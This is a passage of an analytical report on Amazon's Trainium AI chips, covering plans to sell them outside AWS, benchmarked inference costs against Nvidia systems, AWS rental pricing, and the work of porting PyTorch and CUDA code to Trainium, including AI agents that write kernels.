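Amazon has begun preparing to sell Trainium outside AWS. TechSpot, drawing on a November Bloomberg article, reports that Amazon's engineers are testing the chips in data centers that AWS didn't build and with different kinds of networking equipment. Amazon has also brought back Mike Clayville, who helped build AWS's business with large companies, to work out how to sell the chips. The first products will be complete systems ready to use in a customer's own data center, and Graviton may follow.

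Amazon has not announced prices, buyers or an exact date for outside sales. Ehsan (2026), in *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies*, suggests that these omissions may matter more than the announcement itself. It is also unclear which generation Amazon will sell. Xie and colleagues expect Trainium3, while TechSpot mentions both Trainium3 and Trainium4. Trainium3 will be two years old by late 2027, so an outside buyer would probably want a large discount on it.

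AI companies that want their own data centers are likely buyers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers. Anthropic's software already runs on Trainium. Jassy said in April that Amazon would have to decide how many of its existing customers' chips would run in AWS and how many it would supply as "just the chips themselves". The first outside sales could therefore go to companies that already use Trainium, which would do little to widen its customer base.

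Selling chips would also help Amazon's cash flow. When AWS rents out a chip, it pays for the chip, the building and the power connection, then recovers the money over several years. A buyer would pay for the chip up front and provide the building and power itself. But Amazon would give up the rent and probably some sales of storage and other services, which customers tend to buy from the cloud where they run their AI.

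### Competing with a supplier

Trainium already competes with Nvidia's GPUs inside AWS, but Amazon profits from renting out either. If Amazon sold Trainium outside AWS, it would earn nothing from a customer who chose Nvidia instead. The two companies would compete for the same orders while AWS was still taking delivery of the 2 million GPUs.

Customers other than the giant cloud companies account for nearly half of Nvidia's data-center sales, so the market is large. Amazon's plan to ship ready-to-use systems directly addresses Huang's argument that these customers need a complete system and that many rival chips work in only one cloud. But the systems will have to work as well in other companies' buildings as they do in Amazon's own.

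Trainium's main attraction will be its price. TechSpot compares SemiAnalysis's estimate of $20,000 to $25,000 for Trainium3 with about $53,000 for a similar Nvidia product. But a cheaper chip may not do the same amount of work for less money, and Nvidia's high margins give it plenty of room to cut prices. Amazon also competes with Google, whose TPU has already won larger minimum commitments from Anthropic than Amazon has. The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip* described AWS as a laggard in AI chips in December.

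In theory Nvidia could retaliate by sending scarce GPUs to other cloud companies first. That would be costly, since AWS is one of its largest customers, and it would give AWS more reason to rely on Trainium. Jassy had talked publicly about outside sales in April and July, and Nvidia still agreed in August to the GPU plan and to closer work on future Trainium chips. Nvidia evidently thinks it gains more by keeping Amazon as a customer than by treating it as an enemy.

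Selling Trainium outside AWS could increase AWS's need for GPUs. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip business, told Bloomberg that the main challenge would be getting enough chips from TSMC. If supply is still tight in late 2027, each Trainium system Amazon sells to another company will leave AWS with one fewer to rent out, and AWS may have to buy more Nvidia GPUs to replace them.

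## What inference costs on Trainium3 and on Nvidia systems

In the most detailed public test so far, Trainium3 did about twice as much inference per dollar as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the chip's low cost to Amazon, so customers benefit only if AWS passes the saving on. Nvidia's Rubin systems, which AWS began renting out on 1 December 2026, may already do more inference per dollar than Trainium3, depending on their price and how fast customers want answers.

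### Amazon's price-performance claims

In his April letter, published by Amazon, Jassy wrote that Trainium2 had about 30 percent better price-performance (work per dollar) than "comparable GPUs" and that Trainium3 was 30 to 40 percent better than Trainium2. Together, these claims imply that Trainium3 has about 69 to 82 percent better price-performance than those GPUs (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69 and 1.3 × 1.4 = 1.82).

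That lead is over the GPUs Amazon compared with Trainium2. The letter doesn't name them, but Trainium2 went on sale in December 2024, so they were probably from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia's newer chips are far better value. *AgentX* (2026), by Quilici, Shan and Ibarra of SemiAnalysis, reports that the B300, a Blackwell Ultra GPU, did 12 times as much work per dollar as the H100 on one open model. The gap is unusually large because the B300 used 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks. Even so, a chip with an 82 percent lead over Hopper could easily be worse value than Blackwell Ultra.

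### How the AgentX test works

SemiAnalysis built its AgentX benchmark from 393 recorded sessions of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company disguised the content but kept the timing of the requests and the amount of text each one repeated. The test replays the sessions on a server, varying how many run at once.

An agent resends most of the conversation to the model at every step, so its requests grow very long while the replies stay short. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports a median request of about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. A server can save its work on the earlier text in the key-value cache and process only what is new. About 44 percent of the sessions also started sub-agents, short-lived helpers with their own conversations, which cause sudden bursts of new input. The test therefore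 depends on memory, networking and software as well as chip speed.

Amazon submitted the first Trainium3 results on 25 November 2026. They cover GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two versions of a 744-billion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model used 4-bit numbers and ran on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. SemiAnalysis labeled the results an "official preview" that might change as it continued to validate them.

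To convert speed into cost, SemiAnalysis estimates what a large cloud company pays to own and run each chip. This total cost of ownership covers the hardware, the data center and the electricity. The estimate is $1.05 an hour for a Trainium3 chip and $2.31 for a GPU in Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs.

### Why response speed changes the cost

A server generates more tokens in total when it handles many users at once, but each user's answer arrives more slowly. In an earlier AgentX test of the GB300 system, SemiAnalysis measured 17,187 tokens a second per GPU when each user received 130 tokens a second. At 177 tokens a second per user, output fell to 9,535 per GPU. Making the answers 36 percent faster cut each GPU's output by 45 percent and raised the cost of a million tokens from about $0.04 to $0.07.

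SemiAnalysis tests each system at many settings and draws a curve through the best results. A fair comparison uses the same response speed for both chips. Otherwise, a seller could compare its own chip at a slow, cheap setting with a rival's at a fast, expensive one. About nine in ten requests reach or exceed the speeds given in the Trainium3 results.

The token totals include input, most of which the server reuses from its cache. In a median-size request, only 0.3 percent of the tokens are output. If every request were that size, $0.04 per million total tokens would equal roughly $12 per million output tokens.

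### The results, and where the 4 percent comes from

Trainium3 did more work per dollar than the GB300 at every speed Faisal lists. The last column of the table divides each lead by 2.2, the ratio of the two hourly costs, to compare the chips' output regardless of cost.

| Response speed, tokens per second per user | Trainium3's work per dollar (GB300 = 1) | Trainium3's output per chip (GB300 = 1) |
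|---|---|---|
| about 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| about 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| about 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| about 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

The third row explains the much smaller 4 percent lead reported in the press. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) gives both this figure and the 2.28 but doesn't say what the 4 percent measures. The 4 percent is almost certainly the lead in output per chip at the speed where Trainium3 did best. A chip that produces 4 percent more and costs less than half as much produces 2.28 times as much per dollar.

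At the other three speeds, a Trainium3 chip produced slightly less than a GB300 GPU, so its lead there came entirely from its lower cost. Chen and colleagues argue that Annapurna's design also deserves credit, and the specifications support this. Trainium3 nearly matched the GB300 GPU's output with only a sixth of its peak 4-bit compute and about 60 percent of its memory bandwidth.

Part of the explanation is how Amazon divides up the model. GLM is a "mixture of experts", so most of its parameters belong to separate groups, called experts, and each token uses only a few of these groups. Amazon spreads the experts over many chips, so each chip has fewer parameters to read and can use them for tokens from many users. The chips then have to exchange data constantly, which suits Trainium. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) says that the delay on Blackwell's connections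 is several times as long as on Trainium's.

Trainium3 took longer than the GB300 to start answering. At peak performance, about one request in ten waited more than 4.5 seconds for its first token on Trainium3, compared with 1.8 seconds on the GB300. The delay matters because the answers are short. At 250 tokens a second, a 444-token answer takes 1.8 seconds to write, so a request with one of these long waits would take about 6.3 seconds on Trainium3 and 3.6 on the GB300. Quilici and colleagues consider anything up to 5 seconds normal for most agent services, and Trainium3's 4.5-second wait is just within that limit. Chen and colleagues still rate Trainium3 as very competitive on total response time.

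Except for Vera Rubin, Trainium3 also beat every other chip on the benchmark, including AMD's MI355X and Google's TPU. The TPU beat Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs on cost too, so Nvidia faces low-cost competition from more than one cloud company.

Trainium3's lead could change quickly because engineers keep improving the software. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* shows that the cost of running GLM fell by 21 percent on the B300 and 53 percent on the older B200 in a month or two. A 53 percent reduction on the GB300 would shrink Trainium3's largest lead from 2.28 times to about 1.07 times. Trainium3's software is newer to the benchmark, so it may improve just as fast.

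Rankings also vary by model. In August, Nvidia's chips were up to five times as cost-efficient as AMD's on GLM, but AMD's beat Nvidia's GB300 on part of the curve for Kimi K3, another large open model. The Trainium3 results cover only GLM, so they are good evidence about coding agents but weaker evidence about inference in general.

### Whose cost the test counts

The test measures the cost to a company that owns the chips, so the GPU's cost includes Nvidia's profit, while Trainium's includes no such markup. This is the right comparison for Amazon when it decides which chip to install.

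Nvidia's gross profit could account for about 70 percent of the $1.26 difference between the two chips' hourly costs. TechSpot gave a price of $53,000 for a comparable Nvidia product, which comes to $1.21 an hour over five years. At Nvidia's recent gross margin of about 75 percent, about $0.91 of that is gross profit. Nvidia could therefore remove most of Trainium3's advantage by cutting its prices, but it has no reason to while it can sell every GPU it makes.

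A customer pays AWS's rental price, which includes AWS's profit. AWS publishes prices for Capacity Blocks, which are reservations of a set number of machines for a set period. The table compares US prices from July 2026, listed in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, with ownership costs. The ownership costs come from SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* and, for Trainium3, from the AgentX results. AWS was due to revise its prices in October.

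| Accelerator | Estimated cost to own, per hour | AWS reservation price, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | no estimate | $2.24 |
| Trainium3 | $1.05 | not listed |
| Nvidia H100 | $1.17 | $5.19 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $1.86 | $10.58 |
| Nvidia B300 | $2.26 | $14.04 |
| Nvidia GB300 | $2.31 | not listed |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | $3.61 | not listed |

AWS charges four to six times the estimated cost of owning these GPUs. Customers who sign up for longer pay much less. In May, Holori's *AWS p6-b300.48xlarge Price* listed a three-year plan that works out to $7.69 an hour per B300, compared with $17.80 on demand. The largest customers negotiate their own terms. For GB300 UltraServers, AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025) refers customers to a sales representative.

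Of the Trainium chips that compete with current GPUs, only Trainium2 has a public price, and it looks cheap. A B300 costs 6.3 times as much to reserve but has only 3.8 times the 8-bit compute and 2.8 times the memory bandwidth. Judging by specifications, the B300 is better value only for work that uses its 4-bit arithmetic, where it has more than 11 times the compute.

Two of Amazon's claims give a rough idea of Trainium3's price. In Amazon's tests, a Trainium3 chip produced three times as much output as a Trainium2 chip. If it also delivers 30 to 40 percent more output per dollar, as Amazon claims, it must cost 2.1 to 2.3 times as much, or about $4.80 to $5.20 an hour at current rates. That is little more than a third of the B300's price, so customers would get the full benefit of Trainium3's lower cost. But Trainium3 is nearly sold out, so AWS does not need to charge so little, and Amazon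 may have based the two claims on different tasks.

AWS's prices depend more on what customers will pay than on what the chips cost. It raised its reservation prices in January 2026, and InfoQ (2026) reports that the increase covered Trainium2 as well as Nvidia's GPUs. AWS says these prices follow supply and demand, but cloud economist Corey Quinn called the increase "a policy decision, not supply/demand," pointing out that one machine's price had risen from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in every region at once. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reports that a second increase, of about 20 percent, took effect in July.

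Another 20 percent increase would raise the price of Quinn's machine to $47.76, exactly what AWS now charges for a server with eight H200s, which are Hopper-generation GPUs. If it is the same machine, its price has risen 38 percent in a year, even though newer chips should have made it less valuable. Customers evidently can't get as many of the newer chips as they want, which fits the view that AWS is buying whatever it can.

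### Whether Vera Rubin takes the lead

In the speech that Haranas reproduced, Garman said AWS's new Vera Rubin UltraServers have two and a half times the inference performance of GB300 UltraServers. AWS also launched smaller machines with Rubin GPUs. According to Buck, these machines have 2.6 times the GPU compute of their B300 predecessors. One early user is Datadog, whose software helps companies find faults in their computer systems.

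Trainium3 would keep its advantage if Garman's figure of 2.5 times the output is right. A Vera Rubin GPU costs about 1.56 times as much to own as a GB300 GPU, so it would do 1.6 times the work per dollar, compared with 2.0 to 2.3 times for Trainium3.

Nvidia's figures are far higher. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt and that its cost per token is up to 35 times lower. Nvidia measured this with AgentX sessions and a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the results, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*. In Nvidia's GLM results on SemiAnalysis's dashboard, Vera Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3, Faisal reports, and about seven times as many as the GB300.

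Garman's figure and Nvidia's can both be true, because Vera Rubin's lead depends on response speed. Ibarra and colleagues compared GB300 results with tests that CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, ran on an early Vera Rubin rack. The tests used an older DeepSeek model and single requests instead of agent sessions, and SemiAnalysis did not verify them. Vera Rubin did about twice as much work per megawatt as the GB300 when each user received up to 100 tokens a second, and about four times as much at 200. At 300 it did 5.4 times as much, but mainly because the GB300 could barely serve the model that fast, and at 350 the GB300 couldn't serve it at all. A seller can therefore get a very large multiple by choosing a speed that the older system can barely reach.

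| Evidence | Work per dollar (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Trainium3 in AgentX | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| Vera Rubin at Garman's figure | 1.6 |
| Vera Rubin in CoreWeave's tests, up to 100 tokens a second | slightly under 2 |
| Vera Rubin in CoreWeave's tests, about 200 tokens a second | slightly under 4 |
| Vera Rubin in Nvidia's GLM results | about 7 |
| Vera Rubin in Nvidia's DeepSeek V4 Pro results | up to 35 |

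Trainium3 is probably still the cheaper chip for AWS to own when answers can be fairly slow, as in overnight document processing. Vera Rubin is probably cheaper when customers want very fast answers. The speed at which Vera Rubin becomes cheaper is uncertain because AWS's and Nvidia's figures differ so much. Chen and colleagues put Vera Rubin ahead at every speed, but SemiAnalysis relied only on Nvidia's own results.

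For customers, the better buy depends on what AWS charges. A Trainium3 chip produces about as much as a GB300 GPU, so by Garman's figure, a Vera Rubin GPU does the work of 2.5 Trainium3 chips. Trainium3 is then the better buy only if AWS charges more than 2.5 times as much for a Vera Rubin GPU as for a Trainium3 chip. By Nvidia's figure for GLM, a Vera Rubin GPU does the work of about 11 Trainium3 chips, so AWS would have to charge more than about 11 times as much. A Vera Rubin GPU costs 3.4 times as much to own as a Trainium3 chip, so prices in proportion to cost would favor Trainium3 by Garman's figure and Vera Rubin by Nvidia's.

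AWS may also prefer Vera Rubin where electricity is the tightest limit, even if Vera Rubin costs more. If a Trainium3 chip draws 1 to 1.5 kilowatts and a GB300 GPU about 2, Trainium3 does 1.3 to 2 times as much work per kilowatt as the GB300. In CoreWeave's tests, Vera Rubin does about two to four times as much per kilowatt as the GB300. A site with a fixed power supply could therefore sell at least as much inference with Vera Rubin as with Trainium3, and probably more. This would give AWS a reason to order GPUs even if it had enough Trainium chips and its customers weren't attached to Nvidia's software.

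Trainium4 may restore Amazon's lead in late 2027. If a Trainium4 chip's output rises as much as its memory bandwidth, it will be five times that of a Trainium3 chip. The chip would then easily match Garman's figure, but to match Nvidia's figure for Vera Rubin on GLM, it would have to cost no more than about $1.60 an hour to own, or one and a half times as much as Trainium3. That will be difficult because Trainium4 has twice the memory and will probably draw at least two and a half times the power.

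### Amazon's forecast of savings

Jassy expects Trainium to save tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending and to raise AWS's operating margin by several percentage points, but he gave no date for either. Amazon hasn't published what it has saved so far.

The capital savings are plausible. According to estimates in TechSpot, a Trainium3 chip is worth $28,000 to $33,000 less than the comparable Nvidia product. AWS may be installing 1.25 million Trainium chips a year, and if each replaced one such GPU, Amazon would save $35 billion to $41 billion. The true figure for 2026 is lower, since some of those chips are the weaker Trainium2 and Amazon would get a discount on such a large GPU order. Even half of those savings would be close to $20 billion.

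The forecast that margins will gain three to five points also holds up against the GB300. On AWS's revenue of roughly $190 billion a year, that gain would require $6 billion to $10 billion in extra annual profit. Using SemiAnalysis's figures for ownership costs, a year's worth of Trainium3 chips would cost AWS about $14 billion a year less to own and run than the same number of GB300 GPUs.

Both calculations assume that Amazon would otherwise have bought Blackwell Ultra. If it could have bought Vera Rubin instead, and Garman's figure of 2.5 is right, 500,000 GPUs would do the work of 1.25 million Trainium3 chips. The saving would shrink from $14 billion to about $4 billion a year, or about two points of margin. At Nvidia's figure for GLM, there would be no saving. But Vera Rubin has only just become available, and Nvidia can't make enough of it to replace every Trainium chip.

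Amazon also needs enough suitable work for its chips, and good evidence suggests it has enough. Bedrock already runs most of its inference on Trainium, and Anthropic serves its customers from both Trainium2 and Trainium3, according to *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026). Because Amazon chooses Bedrock's chips, AWS can keep the savings there as profit. But Jassy has also promised customers lower costs, and any savings AWS passes on to them won't add to its margin.

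## Which work can move from Nvidia to Trainium

A cheaper chip saves a customer money only if their software runs well on it. Inference on a model that seldom changes is the easiest work to move to Trainium, and much of it has already moved. Research training and programs with a lot of custom GPU code are the hardest to move. Since October 2026, an ordinary AI program has needed only very small changes to run on Trainium, but making it run fast can still take months.

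### What ties customers to Nvidia

CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its GPUs, includes debugging tools, ready-made code for common calculations, and software that lets thousands of GPUs train one model together. Most AI developers rarely use it directly. They write in PyTorch, a free framework that can describe a whole layer of a model in a line or two, and PyTorch calls CUDA to run the calculations. Schultz (2026) reports in *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer* that 85 percent of AI researchers and developers use PyTorch.

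PyTorch calls kernels, short programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Two kernels can give the same answer at very different speeds, depending on how they divide the data and when they move it. Nvidia and outside programmers have been tuning GPU kernels for almost 20 years. None of those kernels runs on Trainium, because they contain instructions for threads and Trainium's engines work on tiles.

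Amazon's counterpart to CUDA is Neuron.

| | CUDA | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch support | mature | public beta since October 2026 |
| Kernels | instructions for threads | instructions for tiles |
| Where it runs | every major cloud and customers' own machines | AWS only, until late 2027 at the earliest |
| Chips in use | several hundred million | probably 2 million to 3 million |

In *Jensen Huang* (Patel), an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang explained why developers stay with CUDA. He said that when something goes wrong, the fault is more likely to be in the developer's own code than in the "mountain of code underneath." He also said that so many GPUs are in use that developers have many places to run their software. And because every cloud has GPUs, a young company can build its software before choosing a cloud. Trainium can't offer that flexibility while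 AWS is the only place to rent it, even if its software improves.

Some of the ties to Nvidia are outside CUDA. Huang said Nvidia's engineers work with the AI labs and often make a lab's software run two or three times as fast. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it*, companies have also built millions of lines of code and daily routines on CUDA, and Amazon once described CUDA in its documents as a major roadblock to adopting Amazon's chips.

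A model's design can favor one chip over another. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who founded the research firm, argues that DeepSeek shaped the experts in its model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that Google's TPUs struggle to run it as a result. A model like that could also run slowly on Trainium, even if it were ported correctly.

Weak software can cancel out any saving on the chip. Quilici and colleagues found that, for one model at one response speed, AMD's chips would have cost more per token than Nvidia's even if AMD had given them away.

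### Moving one PyTorch model

Until recently, PyTorch programs ran on Trainium through a separate system, PyTorch/XLA. It collected operations and ran them later as a group, so developers had to add special commands throughout their code. On 20 October 2026, AWS released a public beta of TorchNeuron, which makes Trainium an ordinary PyTorch device.

Suppose a company trains a language model on Nvidia GPUs. Most of its code is standard PyTorch, but its engineers have written one CUDA kernel of their own. Using the behavior that AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?* describes, the move would go roughly as follows:

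1. The engineers change the device name in the code from "cuda" to "neuron". In the simple training loop shown in *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Simpson, 2026), this is the only change. The model's standard layers and the code that feeds it data stay the same.
2. They run the program in eager mode, in which PyTorch issues operations one at a time. TorchNeuron compiles each operation the first time it meets a new input size, then keeps the result for later. If it has no Trainium version of an operation, the server's CPU does that step instead. The program still works, but it may be slow.
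3. To gain speed, they compile the model as a whole, which takes another line or two of code. The compiler can plan better when it sees many operations together. If the model's next step depends on its data, the compiler may have to split the model into pieces, and if it can't translate an operation at all, the compilation fails.
4. They fix the input sizes, because each new size can force the compiler to start again. The usual method is padding, which means adding blank tokens to short inputs. If the program pads every prompt to 1,024 tokens, a 700-token prompt is 32 percent blanks.
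5. They rewrite the custom kernel in NKI, Amazon's language for Trainium kernels. Training needs a second version that runs backward through the calculation to work out how to adjust the parameters.
6. They decide how to divide the model among chips. PyTorch's standard commands for this work on Trainium, but Neuron treats each core as a separate unit, and a Trainium3 chip has eight. Some ways of splitting a model therefore need new settings.
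7. They retest everything. TorchNeuron treats 64-bit floating-point numbers, the kind that can hold fractions, as 32-bit ones, and an optional setting that merges operations can change the rounding slightly. The engineers have to check that the model still learns and answers as well as before, then measure its speed and cost.

Amazon's slogan, "no rewrite needed", is accurate for the first two steps and for many models that use only standard operations. Schultz describes a demonstration in which Amazon's engineers ran the same training script on a conventional chip and on Trainium, changing only the device setting. The model learned the same things at the same rate on both. That is good evidence that the results were correct, but "rate" probably means progress per training step, which wouldn't measure how long each step took.

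The amount of work early users had to do also depended on whether they just needed their program to run or wanted it to run fast. Cartesia, a voice AI company, ran its usual inference software on Trainium with minimal changes, according to Schultz. Deepgram, another speech company, reported better performance on Trainium2, but only after months of tuning, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026). Reactor's port took a couple of months with Amazon's help.

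TorchNeuron also doesn't support the first Trainium or Inferentia2, an earlier Amazon inference chip, according to *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (박, 2026), a guide for Korean PyTorch users.

### SemiAnalysis's training test

The best outside account of the new software comes from Chen and Patel at SemiAnalysis. In October 2026, their team spent a couple of weeks using Trainium3 racks with TorchNeuron and TorchTitan, a PyTorch program for training large models. They called the experience "great" but ran into a couple of bugs, and judged the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem."

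The direction of the work impressed Chen and Patel most. They write that under the old system, a researcher used to CUDA had to relearn how to write a training loop. AWS has since hired the engineer who led Google's effort to run PyTorch directly on its TPUs. Chen and Patel also rate Trainium's profiler, which records what each part of the chip is doing, well above Nvidia's and AMD's. A good profiler shortens the kind of tuning that took Deepgram months.

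AWS uses up to 80,000 processor cores for automated testing of Trainium's software. Other chip companies had given their engineers so few reliable test machines that SemiAnalysis had to press them for more. Testing on this scale addresses Huang's first argument for CUDA, because developers will trust Trainium only if most of the faults they find are in their own code. But it can't fully replace the years of use in which customers have found CUDA's faults.

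A month later, Chen and colleagues were more positive, writing that Trainium's software had been a huge challenge "but now no longer." Both verdicts can be true, because the November article is mainly about inference, and Amazon itself had prepared the inference test results. SemiAnalysis's staff are also specialists, so an ordinary company would probably find the move harder than they did.

### Why research training is harder to move

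A company that serves a finished model performs the same operations billions of times. If its engineers spend two months making five kernels faster, every later answer costs less. Researchers, by contrast, might try a new way of connecting a model's layers on Monday and abandon it by Friday. Chen and Patel say Trainium used to fall short here, since researchers need good support for a very wide range of PyTorch's functions.

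Porting also makes more financial sense for heavily used products than for experiments. If a port takes $150,000 worth of engineers' time and cuts the computing bill by 30 percent, it pays for itself once the company would otherwise have spent $500,000 on GPUs. A busy chatbot can reach that point quickly, but most experiments never will, and the next experiment may need another port. When an experiment fails on unfamiliar software, the researcher also has to find out whether the idea or the software was at fault.

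Huang uses the same point to defend GPUs. He told Patel that someone inventing a new attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates each token to the others) or a new hybrid of designs wants a chip that is "generally programmable." He also credited much of the improvement between generations of Nvidia chips to new algorithms and kernels. If important new model designs appear first on GPUs, Trainium's engineers will have to catch up each time.

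Once a lab has finished its research and settled on a model design, however, the final training run may occupy thousands of chips for months, which is long enough to justify careful tuning for Trainium. Reinforcement learning, a form of training, is partly inference. The model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and the lab adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts, called rollouts, is the same work as answering users.

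### What already runs on Trainium

Chen and Patel report that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 both to serve its customers and to run its reinforcement-learning rollouts. James Bradbury, Anthropic's head of compute, says on AWS's customer page that almost a million Trainium2 chips train and serve Claude. Amazon had received 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by February 2026, so Anthropic was using around two-thirds of them if the two figures date from about the same time.

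Anthropic can use Trainium because it employs engineers who write kernels. SemiAnalysis reported in December 2025 that Anthropic used its own inference software on Trainium and wrote all of its kernels in NKI. Its success shows what the chip can do, but is little evidence of how a company without such engineers would fare.

The other large body of work is Bedrock's inference. AWS used a private version of vLLM for open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, according to the same article. AWS needs to port each model only once, however many customers use it. Those customers send in text and get text back, so they have no CUDA code to move.

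| Customer | Who adapts the software | Easiest to move | Likely to stay on GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lab with its own kernel engineers | the lab | inference, rollouts, long training runs | early research |
| Company that calls a model through Bedrock | AWS | nearly all of its use | models that AWS hasn't ported |
| Company that runs its own GPU code | the company | inference with standard PyTorch | custom kernels, software that must run in several clouds |

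The third group matters most for the GPU order. In the April interview, Patel suggested that CUDA meant little to Nvidia's biggest buyers because cloud companies and AI labs can write their own kernels. Huang replied that most of the Nvidia chips in AWS serve outside customers, not Amazon's own services. He also dismissed Trainium's growth as "100% Anthropic", leaving out Bedrock's open models and the Trainium contract OpenAI had signed two months earlier. But he was probably right that few companies in the third group had moved.

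### Whether AI agents make ports cheaper

AI coding agents could weaken CUDA's hold by doing the work of scarce kernel engineers. In the boldest example in The Next Web's article, Jeremy Nixon, founder of the startup Infinity, said his team had used agents to rebuild CUDA-like software for the chip company D-Matrix in about 10 hours. Nixon stands to benefit from the claim, and the time taken doesn't show how well the software works.

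*NKI-Agent* (Tang, Huan and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an AI model can write kernels for Trainium. The AWS team asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to write 150 kernels, ranging from single operations to whole sections of a model. When Claude had one attempt and no tools, only 6 percent of its kernels compiled and gave correct answers. When it could compile its code, test it on a Trainium chip and try again, for up to ten turns, 77.3 percent did.

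The tools made such a difference because they let the agent find and correct its errors. In one example, the agent first called a function that doesn't exist in NKI, and the compiler rejected it. Its second version used tiles of the wrong shape. The third compiled but gave wrong numbers, and the fourth was correct. All 150 tasks took about 20 hours, or eight minutes each, whereas an engineer new to NKI might need days for a single kernel.

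At that success rate, a company with 20 custom kernels would still have to finish four or five by hand. Tang and colleagues tested only whether the kernels were correct, not whether they were fast, and they ran each test once, on first-generation Trainium.

Other researchers have used AI to make Trainium kernels faster. Hong, Bhatia and colleagues sped up several of AWS's sample kernels on the first Trainium, one by a factor of 17 (*Speeding up NKI (AWS Trainium) kernels with Autocomp*, 2025). A gain that large suggests the original kernel had plenty of room for improvement. In November 2026, a team at UCLA used an agent to tune a Trainium kernel for *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity*, but guided it with constraints from human experts.

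In April, AWS (2026) released an open-source package that helps coding assistants such as Claude Code write and profile NKI kernels. According to AWS's *Neuron Agentic Development*, the package can also port models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Chen and Patel credit coding agents with speeding up the Neuron team's own work.

Nvidia says agents help it too. The company told The Next Web that developers rely on CUDA's libraries more every year and that it uses agents to build CUDA faster. Huang told Patel that Nvidia uses "a ton of AI" to create its kernels. Agents also have far more CUDA code to learn from. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier agent whose CUDA kernels beat PyTorch's own compiler on at least 92 percent of tasks, which is a harder test than producing correct code.

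Some engineers doubt that writing code was ever the main obstacle. Bing Xu, who sold a chip-software startup to Nvidia, told The Next Web that "verification is the biggest bottleneck." Chris Lattner, whose company Modular makes software that runs on many kinds of chip, called the hype "very overblown" and said the hard part is tuning for real use. The Trainium experiments partly support this view. Agents do well when a computer can check each attempt within minutes, as it can with a single kernel, but checking that a whole model still trains properly can take days and many chips.

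Agents are therefore likely to weaken CUDA's hold on inference first. If they cut the cost of the port in the earlier example from $150,000 to $30,000, the port would pay for itself after $100,000 of GPU spending instead of $500,000, and many more companies would find the move worthwhile. A company that wants to be able to change clouds would still have a reason to stay with Nvidia.

### Who will probably use the 2 million GPUs

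AWS hasn't published a list of customers for the new GPUs, so we can only infer who they are from which work is hard to move to Trainium. The largest group is probably companies that run their own GPU code, including AI startups that build their own models and businesses that adapt open ones. In his December speech, Garman said demand was coming from "almost every single customer segment" (Haranas), which fits a broad group of customers better than a few large labs.

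AI labs will probably also take many of the GPUs, both for research and because they need more computing power than any one kind of chip can supply. OpenAI has its large contract for Nvidia GPUs at AWS, though earlier deliveries may cover much of it. The government systems account for another 100,000 GPUs. A smaller number will go to work that is only partly AI, such as data processing, robot simulation and scientific computing. Customers in these areas have been writing CUDA programs for years, and Trainium's focus on matrix calculations is less useful to them.

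Bedrock and Anthropic's work on AWS should need relatively few of the new GPUs, unless Trainium runs short. This division of work is more certain for 2027 than for 2028. By 2028, TorchNeuron will have been in use for more than a year, and some companies that now rent GPUs because their code runs only on GPUs may be able to choose chips on price.

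## Nvidia technology inside Trainium systems

Nvidia could earn money even when customers choose Trainium over its GPUs, because Amazon is working with two Nvidia technologies for future Trainium systems. NVLink Fusion would connect the chips, and NVHBM would give them faster memory. Neither is in a Trainium product yet. The Trainium4 systems that AWS described in December 2026 use Amazon's own links, and no product with NVHBM has a release date.

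### Why the chips need fast links

The largest models don't fit on one chip. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,100 GB at one byte each. A Trainium3 chip has 144 GiB of memory, so the parameters alone need at least eight chips. Operators often spread a model over many more chips, which have to exchange results at every layer.

Ergo sends each token to eight of its 256 specialized experts, plus one expert that every token uses, according to Xie and colleagues. Suppose a model with the same arrangement has 60 layers and represents each token as 8,000 numbers of two bytes each, or 16 KB. Its operator spreads the 256 experts over 128 Trainium3 chips, two on each, and every chip handles 100 users. To write one more token for each user, the chips repeat four steps in every layer:

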